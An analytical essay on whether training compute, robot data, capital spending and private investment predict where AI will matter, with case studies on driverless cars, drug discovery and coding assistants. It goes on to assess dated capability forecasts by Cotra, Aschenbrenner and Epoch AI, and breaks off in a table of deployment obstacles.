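Robotics has no equivalent of the web or the Protein Data Bank. People have written down a great deal of what they know, but they have seldom recorded the forces and joint movements involved in a task like folding a shirt. Developers usually have to collect examples by having a person steer a robot through the task, and the data may be of limited use for a robot with different arms or cameras.

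OpenVLA is a 2024 research model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Its developers trained it on about 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations pooled from many laboratories, using 64 A100 chips for 14 days. At 40% utilisation, that comes to about 10²² FLOP, roughly three times the compute used for AlphaFold 2 and about the same as for GraphCast. Yet OpenVLA carried out mostly simple tasks, such as moving an object from one place to another, and remained a tool for researchers.

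The most likely reason for the difference is how much of the problem the data covered. Natural proteins share structural patterns, and the archive contained many examples of them. ERA5 covers the whole planet hour by hour. A million robot episodes cover a tiny fraction of the objects, rooms and tasks that a household robot would meet. Feedback is also slower in robotics, because a failed attempt takes real time and may break something.

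Robot data are now growing quickly. In November 2025 the American company Generalist AI announced that it had 270,000 hours of recorded manipulation and was adding 10,000 hours a week. Reading aloud the 17 trillion tokens used to train the language model Trinity Large would take roughly 1.4 billion hours, about 5,000 times the length of Generalist AI's recordings. The gap in information may be smaller, because an hour of video and touch contains information that an hour of speech does not.

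Generalist AI also claims that its robots improve predictably as it adds data. If independent tests confirm this, hours of robot data would be a more informative series for robotics than training compute. The series would still need to be checked against actual use, because developers of driverless cars had far more data and money, yet took longer than many of them expected.

### Misses and false alarms

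The next table tests the simple rule that the systems whose training compute is closest to that of the largest run of their day will matter most to society. The figure for AlphaGo Zero comes from an analysis cited by Sevilla and colleagues, in which GPT-3 used 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The effects on society listed in the table are judgements.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Compared with the largest known run at the time | Effect on society | Result of the rule |
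|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | 2 × 10²³ | the largest | little outside Go and AI research | false alarm |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | 3 × 10²¹ | 1% | a standard tool in biology | miss |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 2 × 10²⁵ | the largest | part of a product used by hundreds of millions | correct |
| GraphCast (2023) | 9 × 10²¹ | 0.04% | helped bring AI into daily weather forecasting | miss |
| OpenVLA (2024) | 1 × 10²² | 0.02% | little outside laboratories | correct |
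| GPT-4.5 (2025) | 1–6 × 10²⁶ | among the largest | small, and soon overtaken by cheaper models | false alarm |

These systems are too few, and too deliberately varied, to show how often the rule works. They do show that it fails in both directions, by large margins. Uncertainty about utilisation could change the estimate of AlphaFold 2's training compute by less than a factor of two, but the estimate would have to be about 100 times higher to match GPT-3's.

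DeepMind may have used what it learned from Go in later systems, which would give AlphaGo Zero a delayed effect. But almost any large project teaches its developers something. If such indirect effects count in the rule's favor, the rule can hardly ever be wrong, and it no longer helps to choose between fields.

Comparing each system with others in its own field would be fairer. AlphaFold 2 used far more compute than earlier protein models, so a series for protein folding might have drawn attention to it. Such a series would need developers in each field to publish their compute on time, which the CASP teams did not do.

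### When one model serves every field

Series by field made more sense when developers built a separate system for each task. Now the same language model may write software and help with mathematical proofs, so its training compute doesn't belong to either field in particular. OpenVLA already had this problem because its developers built it on Llama 2, a language model whose training took about 8 × 10²² FLOP, roughly eight times as much as OpenVLA's robot training.

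Epoch AI's database puts some biology models, such as Evo 2, which learned from genomes, in the same general-purpose category as leading language models. Counting those language models as biology models makes the largest training run in biology several hundred times larger, with no change in what biologists are doing, but leaving them out ignores tools that many biologists use. About a fifth of the models in the database are adapted from other models, and their developers may report only the compute used for the adaptation.

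General models are better in some fields than others, and the differences do not follow total compute in any obvious way. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports separate index scores for mathematics and software engineering. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering was below the 167 of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Claude models have long been better at software and worse at mathematics than their general scores would suggest, although the gap in mathematics may be narrowing. The most natural explanation is that the two companies concentrated on different kinds of training problems, but neither publishes how much of its compute goes to each field.

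Programs can check many answers in mathematics and programming, so developers don't have to pay people to grade the model's attempts during reinforcement learning. For reasoning models, the supply of problems with checkable answers may be a better early sign of progress than dataset size. Automatic checking would also help explain why mathematics advanced so quickly despite having far less written material than ordinary prose. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions with AI. Models solved more than half of them, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

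Mathematicians' use of AI changed even faster. Epoch AI's Tara Abrishami found that the share of math preprints (papers posted before peer review) that mention using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August (*In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*). At fivefold growth a year, the compute of the largest training runs would have risen by only about 70% in those four months. There was no series for mathematics compute that could have shown a turning point.

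Some of this rise may come from authors who already used AI in April but began to mention it only once colleagues did. An acknowledgement can also cover anything from polishing the English to finding the proof. The share of preprints that credit AI with a substantial contribution to the research is more informative. In August it was 6%, about a quarter of the share that acknowledged AI at all.

*LLM use is acknowledged almost as often as specialized AI tools* (Abrishami, October 2026) reported that 17% of biology preprints acknowledged using a large language model, nearly as many as acknowledged specialised tools such as AlphaFold. The two kinds of tool do different work, so similar percentages do not mean similar scientific value. A biologist may use a language model to write analysis code and AlphaFold to predict the structure that the paper is about.

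Still, a field-by-field series that added up the compute of every specialised biology model would now miss tools that appear in about one preprint in six. Counting acknowledgements includes these tools, but it measures adoption only after it has happened.

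## Does spending show where AI will be put to use?

User counts show adoption only after it has happened, so forecasters often look to spending for an earlier sign. News reports tend to lump together spending by cloud companies on data centres, by investors on shares in AI companies, and by customers on AI products. These groups are betting on different outcomes, so their spending can predict different things.

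| Kind of spending | Recent figure | What it could predict | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure | $720–740 billion planned by four companies for 2026 | total computing capacity one to three years ahead | what the chips will run |
| Private investment in AI companies | $345 billion in 2025 | uses that investors expect to pay off | when those uses will arrive, if at all |
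| Customers' purchases | $16.8 billion for Anthropic alone in the third quarter of 2026 | use over the next few months | free use, and what buyers gain |

### What the data centres are for

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the spending plans for 2026 that four companies gave after their October results. Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In the third quarter they spent more than $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The expected total for the year is nearly three times the level of two years earlier, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026).

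Spending plans are a good but inexact guide to the next few quarters. The planned total has risen by 12–16% since January, when it was about $640 billion. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion in October because suppliers were late in delivering capacity, but someone who saw only the lower figure might have mistaken the cut for weaker demand. Amazon's total also includes warehouses and delivery equipment.

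Capex is an even weaker guide to who will use the chips. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. With the frontier labs inside Google and Meta included, the total was probably still below half. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of its machine-learning capacity went to its cloud business, and its recommendation systems used part of the rest. Meta owned about a tenth, and outside estimates from mid-2025 split its share about evenly between frontier AI and the systems that choose posts and adverts for its users.

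Epoch AI doesn't break down the remainder, but thinks it probably includes smaller language-model developers, companies that run open-weight models, and models for sound, images, biology and robotics. Its figures for Google and Meta are tentative. Even so, a forecaster who assumed all new data centres were for training and running frontier models would be wrong about more than half of the chips.

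Owners can also change how a data centre is used after building it. xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis for its own Grok models, then agreed in 2026 to rent the whole site, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic. The switch from one company's products to another's would not have shown up in capex figures or satellite images.

### Where investors put their money

Private investment looks more promising because analysts can sort it by field. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual collection of AI statistics from Stanford HAI, puts the 2025 total at $344.7 billion, more than double the 2024 figure. The table shows some of the report's 25 investment categories.

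| Area | Private investment in 2025 | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure, models, research and governance | $143.2 billion | 42% |
| Data management and processing | $31.6 billion | 9% |
| Internet of things (connected devices) | $14.6 billion | 4% |
| Medical and healthcare | $11.8 billion | 3% |
| Pharmaceutical | $10.6 billion | 3% |
| AI agents | $8.0 billion | 2% |
| Autonomous vehicles | $7.9 billion | 2% |
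| Robotics | $7.8 billion | 2% |
| Legal | $3.8 billion | 1% |
| Marketing and digital advertising | $2.5 billion | 1% |

The largest category is the least informative about where AI will be used, because general-purpose models can serve almost any field. The list has no category for coding assistants, although they were among the fastest-growing AI products of the year. It also leaves out government money. Chinese state-backed funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023, while recorded private investment in China was $12.4 billion in 2025.

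A single deal can greatly change the total for a smaller category. Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' finances, reports that Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, raised $16 billion in 2026. That is twice what the whole autonomous-vehicle category received in 2025. Next year's chart may therefore show a surge in driverless-car investment that comes almost entirely from one company.

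A survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reproduced by Stanford HAI, allows a rough comparison between investment and use. In business, legal and professional services, 58% of respondents said their organisations used AI for knowledge management in 2025. In consumer goods and retail, 51% said theirs used it for marketing and sales. These rates were among the highest in the survey, yet companies making legal tools had received only about 1% of private investment, as had companies making marketing tools. Customers in both markets could buy a general model instead.

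The comparison is imperfect because money invested in 2025 should predict use some years later, and because the survey records whether an organisation uses AI but not how much. A proper test of the idea needs a field with a longer record.

### Driverless cars

Investors committed large sums to driverless cars well before the cars could carry passengers without help. Cameron Kerry and Jack Karsten of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, counted about $80 billion in disclosed deals between August 2014 and June 2017. Much of that money bought existing businesses, such as the Israeli company Mobileye, so the sum spent on new development was smaller.

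The table compares some of the largest investments with the dates companies promised and the service passengers could buy. Waymo's own ride counts for 2024 to 2026 come from Quartz, InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* and Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*. The count for December 2025 comes from Sacra.

| Year | Investment | Promise | Paid rides with nobody at the wheel |
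|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | General Motors (GM) buys Cruise | Ford: a ride service in 2021 | none |
| 2017 | Intel buys Mobileye for $15.3 billion; Ford commits $1 billion to Argo AI | GM: large-scale city service in 2019 | none |
| 2018 | SoftBank and Honda commit $5 billion to Cruise | Waymo: enough cars within a few years for a million trips a day | none |
| 2019 | Uber's driverless unit raises $1 billion | Tesla: a million robotaxis in 2020 | none open to the public |
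| 2020 | Waymo raises about $3 billion | | Waymo opens in part of the Phoenix area |
| 2021 | Cruise raises $2.75 billion and Waymo $2.5 billion | | Phoenix area only |
| 2022 | GM puts another $1.35 billion into Cruise | | Cruise starts charging in San Francisco |
| 2023 | | Waymo: ten times as many rides by summer 2024 | about 10,000 a week for Waymo in May |
| 2024 | Alphabet pledges up to $5 billion to Waymo | | 50,000 a week in May, 100,000 in August |
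| 2025 | $7.9 billion across the field | | 250,000 a week in April, 450,000 in December |
| 2026 | Waymo raises $16 billion | | 500,000 a week in March |

The first public driverless taxi service opened four years after the wave of deals in 2016, and weekly rides reached 100,000 after eight years and 500,000 after ten. Each lag is seven years longer if counted from 2009, when Google began the project that became Waymo. A forecaster who saw the spending in 2017 and predicted driverless taxis would have been right about the application, but would have had no good way to tell from the spending whether to expect them in 2020 or 2030.

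The companies' own target dates were misleading. Ford never opened its service. GM's Cruise began charging passengers three years late, and California suspended its permits in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it. Tesla began selling rides in Austin in 2025, five years late, with an employee in the passenger seat.

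In 2018, Waymo planned for up to 20,000 cars making a million trips a day, or 50 per car. In November 2026, Sacra counted about 4,000 cars and more than 500,000 trips a week, or about 18 trips per car per day. The plan called for about five times as many cars, each making nearly three times as many trips.

Waymo, on the other hand, correctly predicted in 2023 that its rides would grow tenfold from 10,000 a week by the following summer. It announced 100,000 a week in August 2024. Waymo already had a working service when it made the prediction, so it was extrapolating from past use and not from how much investors had paid.

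Even that kind of forecast can fail quickly. Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold between May 2024 and March 2026, doubling about every 6.6 months. At that pace they would have passed a million by November 2026, but the latest count was still given only as more than 500,000, which may hide some growth. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) uses state data to show that Waymo completed about 357,000 rides a week in California in September, a record after a slow summer. Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger.

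Driverless taxis are also still a small business. Uber handled roughly 40 million trips a day worldwide at the end of 2025, including deliveries, and 500,000 driverless rides a week is about 0.2% of that. Sacra estimates Waymo's annualised revenue at $355 million in February 2026. At that rate, Waymo's total revenue would take 45 years to match the amount it raised in 2026.

Investment totals gave little indication of whether autonomous vehicles were in public use. The 2019 edition of Stanford's report put recent investment in them at $7.7 billion, when the public could not buy a driverless ride. The 2025 figure was $7.9 billion, when Waymo was nearing half a million rides a week and Baidu had reported about 250,000 in China. The report has since changed its categories, so the two totals may not cover quite the same companies, but they do not reflect the large increase in use.

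Investment was no better a predictor of which company would succeed. By the end of 2021, eight US developers had each received roughly a billion dollars or more: Waymo, Cruise, Argo AI, Uber's driverless unit, Aurora, Zoox, Nuro and Motional. Three of the eight had failed or left the field by the end of 2025. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo in 2022, GM ended Cruise's taxi business, and Uber sold its unit to Aurora. Of the other five, only Waymo sold driverless taxi rides on a large scale. Aurora had turned to trucks, Nuro had given up building its own delivery robots, Zoox was giving free rides in Las Vegas, and Motional was still testing. These were the best-funded companies, and the failure rate among smaller ones may well be higher.

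### Drug discovery

Investors in AI drug discovery have waited about as long, with fewer results so far. Stanford's 2021 report counted more than $13.8 billion of private investment in AI for drugs and cancer in 2020, 4.5 times the 2019 level and more than any other field received. Yet by the end of 2025, no regulator had approved a new drug with an AI-designed molecule. The closest case was baricitinib, an existing arthritis drug that the British company BenevolentAI used AI to identify in early 2020 as a possible COVID-19 treatment. US regulators approved it for that use in 2022.

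The lack of approvals does not yet show that the investors were wrong. In 2020, Exscientia, another British company, announced the first human trial of an AI-designed molecule, which its developers dropped after that trial. According to BIO, the US biotechnology trade association, approved drugs take an average of about ten years to go from first human trial to approval. An AI-designed drug that entered trials in 2020 and took the average time would be approved around 2030, however good the software was.

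Trial results give an earlier indication. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed phase I, which mainly tests safety. Only four of ten had passed phase II, the first test of whether a drug works in patients. The phase I rate is well above the industry's usual rate, but the phase II rate is close to normal, and ten molecules are too few to show a difference. AI may be helping chemists design safer molecules without yet making it much easier to find one that treats the disease.

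A ten-year delay makes investment an early signal for forecasters, but a very hard one to check. Someone who began trusting the series on drugs in 2020 still wouldn't know whether it was reliable. Researchers can start using AI much sooner. Biologists adopted AlphaFold within months and needed no regulator's permission.

### Coding assistants

Coding assistants went from first product to large revenue much faster. Microsoft's GitHub began selling Copilot in June 2022, a year after a public preview. Anthropic put Claude Code, which can carry out multi-step programming tasks, on general sale in May 2025. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Claude Code's annualised revenue passed $2.5 billion in less than a year, seven times Sacra's estimate for Waymo.

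Anthropic's early decision to train its models for coding drew in business customers, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, which is based on the filing for the company's first public share sale. The company's total revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts revenue for the third quarter of 2026 alone at $16.8 billion. Coding revenue is lower than these totals, which include other uses of Claude, but higher than Claude Code's revenue, because the makers of rival coding tools also pay Anthropic to use its models.

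Programmers could start using the coding product on the day they bought it. They already worked on computers, they could run the code to check it, and most mistakes set them back by minutes. A driverless car needs a fleet, depots and permission in each state or city, and its mistakes can kill people. These differences explain the delays better than the sums invested do. They are also visible in advance, so a forecaster could check how long it takes to test a product in any field and how much damage a failure does.

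Anthropic's revenue growth slowed sharply in 2026. Revenue grew 2.5-fold between the first and second quarters, but by only about 45% in the third. Hindustan Times' *Don't expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026) reports that large customers such as Meta and Microsoft have been pushing staff towards in-house tools, and that many companies now limit what their engineers spend on AI. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is close to saturation. One quarter is too little evidence to tell, but the answer matters a great deal for data centres planned on the assumption that demand will keep rising.

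### Which came first, the money or the capability?

Investors funded driverless cars for years before there was anything to sell, but much of the money for AI coding tools came after they were already selling well. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, had raised less than $200 million when it announced $100 million in annual recurring revenue in January 2025. It raised $900 million that June and $2.3 billion in November, by which time its annual recurring revenue had passed $1 billion. A forecaster who waited for a large investment in coding tools would have noticed the field only after customers were already paying for them.

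Anthropic's accounts show a similar order. Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 86 times that of the last quarter of 2024, which implies about $195 million for the 2024 quarter. Revenue had already risen to $376 million in the first quarter of 2025. Claude Code came out in late February of that quarter, and only as a preview, so it can hardly explain most of the increase. Customers were buying the underlying models before Anthropic had a successful coding product of its own.

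Anthropic's compute spending then followed its revenue. Epoch AI reports that the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending was expected to double in the second, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. Compute spending fell from 251% of sales in early 2025 to 48% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. In dollars, it rose from about $0.9 billion a quarter to $5.6 billion. Compute spending grew sixfold while revenue grew about 31-fold, so a sales forecast based on compute spending would have been far too low.

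Spending still affects capability and sales. Anthropic needed earlier investment to train the models that customers wanted, and it has since struggled to find enough chips to serve those customers. When spending and sales rise together, a chart of the two cannot show which is driving the other. The same is true of revenue and capability. Anthropic's revenue grew ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025, while ECI scores were also rising.

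The three kinds of spending are also linked. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic has committed to spend at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud services, Daily Sabah reports. Google is also both an investor and a supplier. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) adds that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The same dollar can therefore appear as private investment, then as a customer's purchase of computing, and then as part of the spending on a new data centre, so a rise in all three series is less than three separate pieces of evidence.

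Some of the spending is based on forecasts of demand. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion over a decade, much of which it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity. Understanding AI estimates that the company would need hundreds of billions of dollars in yearly revenue to recoup its commitments. These contracts are good evidence that Anthropic's managers expect demand to grow, but they don't independently confirm that prediction.

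### From spending to profit

Epoch AI has compared the AI boom with investment in the internet in 1999. Online sales took about a decade to match the amount invested that year. US Census Bureau figures put online retail sales at about $28 billion in 2000 and $145 billion in 2009. Investors correctly expected people to shop online, but many lost their money before it happened. Webvan, an online grocer, raised hundreds of millions of dollars and went bankrupt in 2001, about two decades before ordering groceries online became common.

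AI companies already have far larger sales than the internet companies of 1999 did, so the delay may be shorter this time. But sales to businesses will last only if the customers benefit, and purchases are a poor measure of whether they do. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Only 37% of respondents reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not grown since the year before.

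One possible reason is that companies are paying for software and training now and expect the gains later. Another is that competition is forcing them to pass savings on to customers, and a third is that the tools are less useful than buyers hoped. The survey doesn't show which is right, but they lead to different forecasts. Companies in the first two cases have good reason to keep buying, while those in the third will eventually cut back, even if the data centres built to serve them are already running.

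## How have dated capability forecasts built on compute fared?

Enough time has passed to compare three well-known forecasts that put dates on AI capabilities with events: Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors", Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* and Epoch AI's 2025 report *AI in 2030*. All three start from growth in compute, but they differ in how they infer capabilities from it, and that inference has proved harder to check than the growth itself.

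### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra, then a researcher at the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wanted to estimate the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. No benchmark measures progress towards that, so she asked when a developer could afford the compute to train a single model capable of it. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she called affordability a proxy and gave reasons the real date could be earlier or later.

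To estimate the compute required, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation it took to produce one. The answer depends on what counts as the brain's "training". Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, a 2022 guide to the model, lists six possible answers, called anchors, and the weight she gave each.

| Anchor | What training would have to match | Median FLOP | Weight |
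|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | one brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | a brain-like network, with feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | a network with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | a brain-like network, with feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | a brain-like network, with feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
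| Evolution | all animals' computation since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The horizon is the amount of experience a model must process to determine whether a change to its weights has helped. Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that every anchor was far too low.

These figures assume the training methods of 2020. She then projected what a developer could afford:

affordable compute = spending × operations per dollar × gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020

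Cotra expected the price of computing to halve about every two and a half years, and the compute needed for a given performance to halve every two to three years. She assumed the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that the cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the world's largest economy.

A rough calculation for 2050 compares the compute available with the anchors' estimates of the compute needed. If the US economy grows 3% a year, 1% of its GDP will be about $500 billion. Cotra estimated that a dollar bought 10¹⁷ operations in 2020. Thirty years of halving prices would multiply that by about 4,000, and better methods would multiply it by about 4,000 again. Spending $500 billion would then buy the equivalent of roughly 8 × 10³⁵ FLOP, which exceeds the median for four of the six anchors. Those four have 60% of the weight.

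Cotra also limited how far methods could improve and allowed a wide range around each median, so her model gave a somewhat lower probability of 47% by 2050, with 8% by 2030 and 78% by 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. She released the work in September 2020 and warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux".

### The 2022 revision

Two years later Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised her probability for 2036 from 15% to 35%. Few of the reasons she gives in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) concern how much compute developers would have.

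Most importantly, she lowered the bar for what a model would have to do. She had imagined a model that could do almost anything a remote worker does, including scientific research. She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the automated researchers would soon produce the rest. She therefore reduced her estimates of the model size and training horizon required. She also gave more weight to the idea that a language model scaled up to about the size of a brain might suffice, and she had seen models improve on several benchmarks faster than forecasters expected.

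Most of the ten-year shift in her forecast came from a change in what she thought the compute had to achieve. She also corrected one compute figure, after finding that a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as many operations as she had assumed. But the long-run rates in her original model combine to give compute growth of about 2.5× a year, so that correction moves the forecast by only about two and a half years.

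### Which of her inputs failed

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares the inputs to Cotra's model with what happened. It relies on calculations by John Crox, who in 2025 assessed Tom Davidson's later version of the model. Cotra and Davidson had both expected effective compute to grow about 3.6× a year. Using Epoch AI's data, Crox put the actual rate at 10.7×, the product of 3.6× from more compute and 3.0× from better methods.

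The forecasts of spending and chip prices were accurate, but they did not account for training runs getting longer. The large error was in algorithmic efficiency, which was forecast to improve only 1.3× a year, rather than 3.0×. Over six years, 1.3× a year compounds to about 5×, and 3.0× a year to about 730×.

Cotra had drawn mainly on one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI. They retrained six image classifiers and found that matching AlexNet's performance took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, which is a halving every 16 months, or an improvement of about 1.7× a year. Cotra lowered this rate because she suspected that researchers could optimise for a narrow benchmark more easily than for general ability. Even the unadjusted figure would have been much too low, and her adjustment made the error worse. She had acknowledged that this rate was the part of the model she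 had spent least time on. Alexander attributes the low figure to the choice of task, since matching AlexNet was easy by 2019 and left researchers little room to improve.

The predicted date depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. The table shows how long it would take to grow from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in mid-2020 to 10³⁴ FLOP, which is between the genome and medium-horizon anchors.

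| Growth in effective compute | Years needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× a year (Cotra's long-run rates) | 27 | 2047 |
| 3.6× a year (Alexander's figure for Cotra and Davidson) | 19 | 2039 |
| 10.7× a year (Crox, from Epoch AI's data) | 10 | 2030 |

Crox also got 2030 when he put the higher rate into Davidson's full model. Alexander concludes that Cotra's headline date was about twenty years too late, but he is comparing it with more recent forecasts, because the event has not happened. Cotra's definition required the world economy to grow about ten times as fast as it does now. If such growth began in 2050, her median would be right even though one of her main inputs was badly wrong.

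### Is the method sound?

Other critics object to the anchors themselves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued that biological quantities had no established connection to what AI would need, and that new methods would probably make the calculation irrelevant. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* extends this argument by explaining when rough estimates work. If an estimate multiplies five quantities that are each wrong by about a factor of two, some errors cancel, and the answer is typically wrong by a factor of 4.6. But if one of the five has no connection to reality, careful work on the other four cannot make the estimate reliable.

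The evolution anchor is the easiest to criticise. Cotra estimated it by assuming that the average animal in evolutionary history computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm. Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors offset each other, and that keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the answer. His critic finds this defence weak, because the process that produced two absurd estimates may have produced the middle ones too.

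The critic is right that nobody has checked any of the anchors, but faster growth makes the choice between them matter less. Their medians span 13 orders of magnitude, which takes 33 years to cross at 2.5× a year but under 13 years at 10.7×.

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited superforecasters, people with an excellent record on short-term questions, for a forecasting tournament in 2022. When Cotra's model uses their predictions as inputs, it gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Asked directly, the median superforecaster gave 3.75%. The superforecasters evidently did not believe that affordable compute would lead to transformative AI as reliably as the model assumes.

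Epoch AI's Direct Approach estimates the required compute from scaling laws for text prediction rather than from the brain, but its results are still sensitive to growth rates. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports that when analysts entered forecasts from the same tournament into the model, the growth of spending made the largest difference to the results, closely followed by algorithmic progress.

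### Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He judged GPT-2 (2019) to be about as able as a preschool child and GPT-4 (2023) about as able as a clever secondary-school pupil. He then added up the orders of magnitude between the two models and asked when another jump of that size would come.

| Source of improvement | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 2023 to the end of 2027 |
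|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 orders of magnitude | 2–3 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| Effective compute | 4.5–6 | 3–6, with a best guess of about 5 |
| "Unhobbling" | from text predictor to chatbot | from chatbot to agent |

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He added that large numbers of automated researchers might then make a decade's progress in algorithms within a year.

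His best guess for effective compute works out to 18-fold growth a year, which is faster than Crox's 10.7× but almost the same as the 17.5× implied by Whitfill's central estimate of algorithmic progress. He also expected training compute to grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that forecast has held up so far. Grok 4 used about 24 times as much training compute as GPT-4, an increase of 1.4 orders of magnitude in two years and four months.

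The other half of the argument is weak because no one has measured the difference in ability between a preschool child and a school pupil on a scale that extends to professional researchers. A second increase in compute of the same size won't necessarily raise ability by the same amount, especially in parts of a job that schools don't test.

Aschenbrenner's forecast is also hard to test because it includes "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model make better use of the ability it already has, such as giving it tools or time to think. He was right that longer thinking would bring large gains, and o1-preview appeared three months after his forecast. But he put no number on unhobbling, so his total is compatible with almost any result. He could credit unhobbling if capability rises faster than effective compute, or say that it has yet to come if capability rises more slowly.

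### How automated is AI research?

The deadline is still more than a year away, and the best available measures come from the companies themselves. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led. In June, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May.

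In the same month as Anthropic's post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that completes well-defined tasks a skilled researcher would need a few days to do, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that a person had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

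Outside evidence is less favourable. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two case studies are not conclusive, but they suggest that the share of a company's code written by AI is a poor guide to whether AI can judge which results are worth having. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argues in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that scores on OpenAI's tests of real research tasks have been flat.

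OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it meets that target, Aschenbrenner's 2024 forecast will have been only a few months early, which would be impressive. It would still be weak evidence for his method, because the companies measure tasks and code and haven't said how those measures relate to orders of magnitude of compute.

### How *AI in 2030* sets its dates

Epoch AI published *AI in 2030* in September 2025. Google DeepMind commissioned the report, but Epoch stated that the conclusions were its own. Unlike Cotra and Aschenbrenner, *AI in 2030* does not predict when general intelligence will arrive. It argues that nobody can do so by extrapolating, because some important tasks show no progress yet and so offer no trend to extend. It forecasts only the minimum that AI will be able to do in software engineering, mathematics, molecular biology and weather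 prediction.

The argument has two parts. In the first, training compute keeps growing at its past rate until 2030, for a total increase comparable to the one between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The second part extends the trend in benchmark scores. For each benchmark the authors kept only the models that had plausibly set a record when they came out. They rescaled the scores so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect result as 1, then fitted an S-shaped curve:

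score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t is the date, t₀ is the date when the score reaches one half, and k sets how steeply the score rises. On such a curve, the logarithm of score ÷ (1 − score) grows at a constant rate. For example, if the best score on a benchmark were 20% at first and 70% a year later, the curve would reach 95% about 11 months after that.

Training compute does not appear in the formula. The paper argues that the curves will continue because compute drives progress and will keep growing. Someone who attributed progress to better data or cleverer researchers would fit the same curve and get the same dates.

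### From benchmark to use

People may not use a system even if it scores highly, so Epoch AI also rated four obstacles to deployment in each field. In the table, a plus means the obstacle looks manageable, and a minus means it could prevent adoption. A doubled sign means Epoch AI was more confident in the rating.

| Field | Reliability | Fit with existing work | Cost | Specialist data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
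| Software engineering | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Mathematics | + | ? | ++ | + |
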